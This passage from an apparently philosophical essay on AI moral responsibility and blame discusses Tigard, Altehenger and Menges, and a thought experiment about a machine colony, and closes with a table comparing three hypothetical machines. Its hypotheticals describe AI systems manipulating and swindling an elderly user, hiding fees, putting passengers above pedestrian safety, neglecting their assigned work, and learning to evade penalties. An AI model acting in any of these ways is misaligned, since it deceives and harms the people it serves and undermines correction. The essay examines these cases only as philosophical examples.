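Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, looks for ways of holding machines responsible, whereas Floridi and Sanders widen the definition of an agent. According to Gogoshin, Tigard relies on David Shoemaker's view that responsibility has several forms. An act can reflect an agent's character, its judgments or its regard for others, and a machine that lacks one of these may still be responsible in another way. Iago's manipulation reflects something like a character, and Iago could tell us exactly why it chose Edith. Keeper could at most say which rule it had applied. Zombie might be responsible in all three ways, unless regard for others has to be felt.

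Tigard admits that his proposal departs from the robust responsibility that people ascribe to each other, and that some philosophers will find it unsatisfying. R. Jay Wallace, for example, objects that accounts based on consequences may fail to distinguish wrongdoers from everyone else. Tigard answers that he is looking for general ways to hold many kinds of things responsible. He also notes that penalties are less likely to work on a system that is more intelligent than people. Iago might respond to a fine by learning which tricks people notice.

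Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that people have a reason to blame AI systems even if the systems aren't responsible for what they do, because blame would still serve much of its purpose. Other considerations can outweigh this reason. They focus on systems that have goals and some representation of the world, and act on both. They doubt that blame could give such a system what it deserves, because blame probably couldn't hurt it, and they don't think that hurting the guilty is good in itself anyway. But blame might still improve the system's behaviour if the system or its engineers learned from it.

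Most of their other examples don't depend on the system understanding anything. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, pedestrians can protest that their safety matters, show each other what they stand for and start a conversation about how cars should behave. People do something similar when they condemn long-dead slaveholders. Blame can also be a way to change a relationship. If a machine that draws up the staff rota starts neglecting it to search for bargains online, its users can stop relying on it.

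It is normally unfair to blame someone who isn't blameworthy, because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges think this objection doesn't apply to AI systems that blame can't harm. Keeper and Zombie are such systems, but Iago is conscious and might mind being blamed, so people still have to ask whether Iago is blameworthy before they blame it.

Blaming the car could let its manufacturer escape blame. Altehenger and Menges agree that this is sometimes a good enough reason not to blame the car. But they add that sometimes no person is at fault, and that it may be important to support a victim at once, when the person at fault isn't there. These are fair points, but Edith's daughter could support her just as well by saying that the undisclosed fee was wrong and complaining to the company. The comparison with slaveholders is also imperfect, because the slaveholders deserved blame. If the daughter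 found out that Keeper had no idea that Edith was anything but an account, she might cancel the contract, but it would be odd for her to go on resenting Keeper. Altehenger and Menges use "blame" broadly enough to include cancelling the contract. In that sense they are probably right that people have reason to blame Keeper, but this doesn't make it a moral agent.

### A colony without secrets

The three machines all deal with humans, so a human's understanding is a natural standard for theirs. Semler expects that moral agents without consciousness would learn moral concepts very differently from people. A being could differ from humans even more than that and perhaps still understand blame.

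In one possible future, a colony of machines on a distant moon instantly shares everything its members learn. No member has ever believed something the others knew to be false, so none of them has the idea of a false belief. They would all say that Maxi will look for his chocolate where it really is. But each has its own battery and body to maintain, so their needs differ. During a storm, a member called Orla takes more than its share of the power, and another member can't get back to shelter. The stranded machine sends Orla a message saying that Orla knew it needed the power and gave its need no weight.

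To understand this, Orla has to know that the other machine needed the power and minds about losing it. It also has to see that the complaint is about its own choice, and that it could have chosen differently. It doesn't need to understand sarcasm, embarrassment, or even mistaken beliefs. One premise of the address argument was that a wrongdoer must understand that someone *believes* it showed too little regard. In the colony, such beliefs are always true, so Orla can treat the complaint as a plain statement of what it did. If Orla then gives up some of its power to rescue the other machine, and shares fairly in the next storm because of what happened in this one, it seems to have understood the blame well.

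A defender of the middle reading could say that Orla understands only part of what blame is, because it can't conceive of an unfair accusation. This would be a serious handicap on Earth. If Edith blamed Orla for money that her bank had lost, Orla might not understand what she said. To deal with her, it would have to learn that humans sometimes say and believe false things. But it could learn to check whether a complaint was true, and to tell Edith if it wasn't, long before it could follow the conversation at a dinner party. And its confusion about Edith wouldn't excuse what it did in the storm. A human visitor to the colony might do worse than Orla at first, by looking for hidden motives where there were none.

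The story assumes that a machine could have the idea of minding without the idea of being mistaken. This is plausible, since young children seem to understand wanting before they understand false belief. If Orla is possible, a being can understand blame without an adult human's theory of mind, and can understand some blame without meeting every requirement of the middle reading.

### How the machines fare

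The table uses the performance standard to judge whether each machine meets the requirement. A machine that meets it may still fail to be a moral agent for some other reason. The last two rows cover ways of holding a machine responsible that don't imply it deserves blame.

| Test | Iago | Keeper | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, weak reading | Passes | Fails | Passes, unless grasping feelings requires having some |
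| Theory of mind, middle reading | Passes | Fails | Passes, with the same doubt |
| Theory of mind, strong reading | Passes | Fails | Passes, with the same doubt |
| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Responds to moral reasons | Fails | Fails, except perhaps in simple cases | Passes |
| Conscious, free and knows right from wrong | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
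| Semler's four capacities | Fails on moral reasons | Fails on moral reasons and understanding | Passes |
| Aware of its actions as its own | Passes | Unclear | Passes, unless this requires consciousness |
| Behaves reliably by moral norms | Fails if it swindles constantly | Passes | Passes |
| Responsible in at least one of several forms | Yes, for its character and judgments | Barely | Yes, perhaps in every form |
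| People have some reason to blame it | Yes, but blame might be unfair | Yes | Yes |
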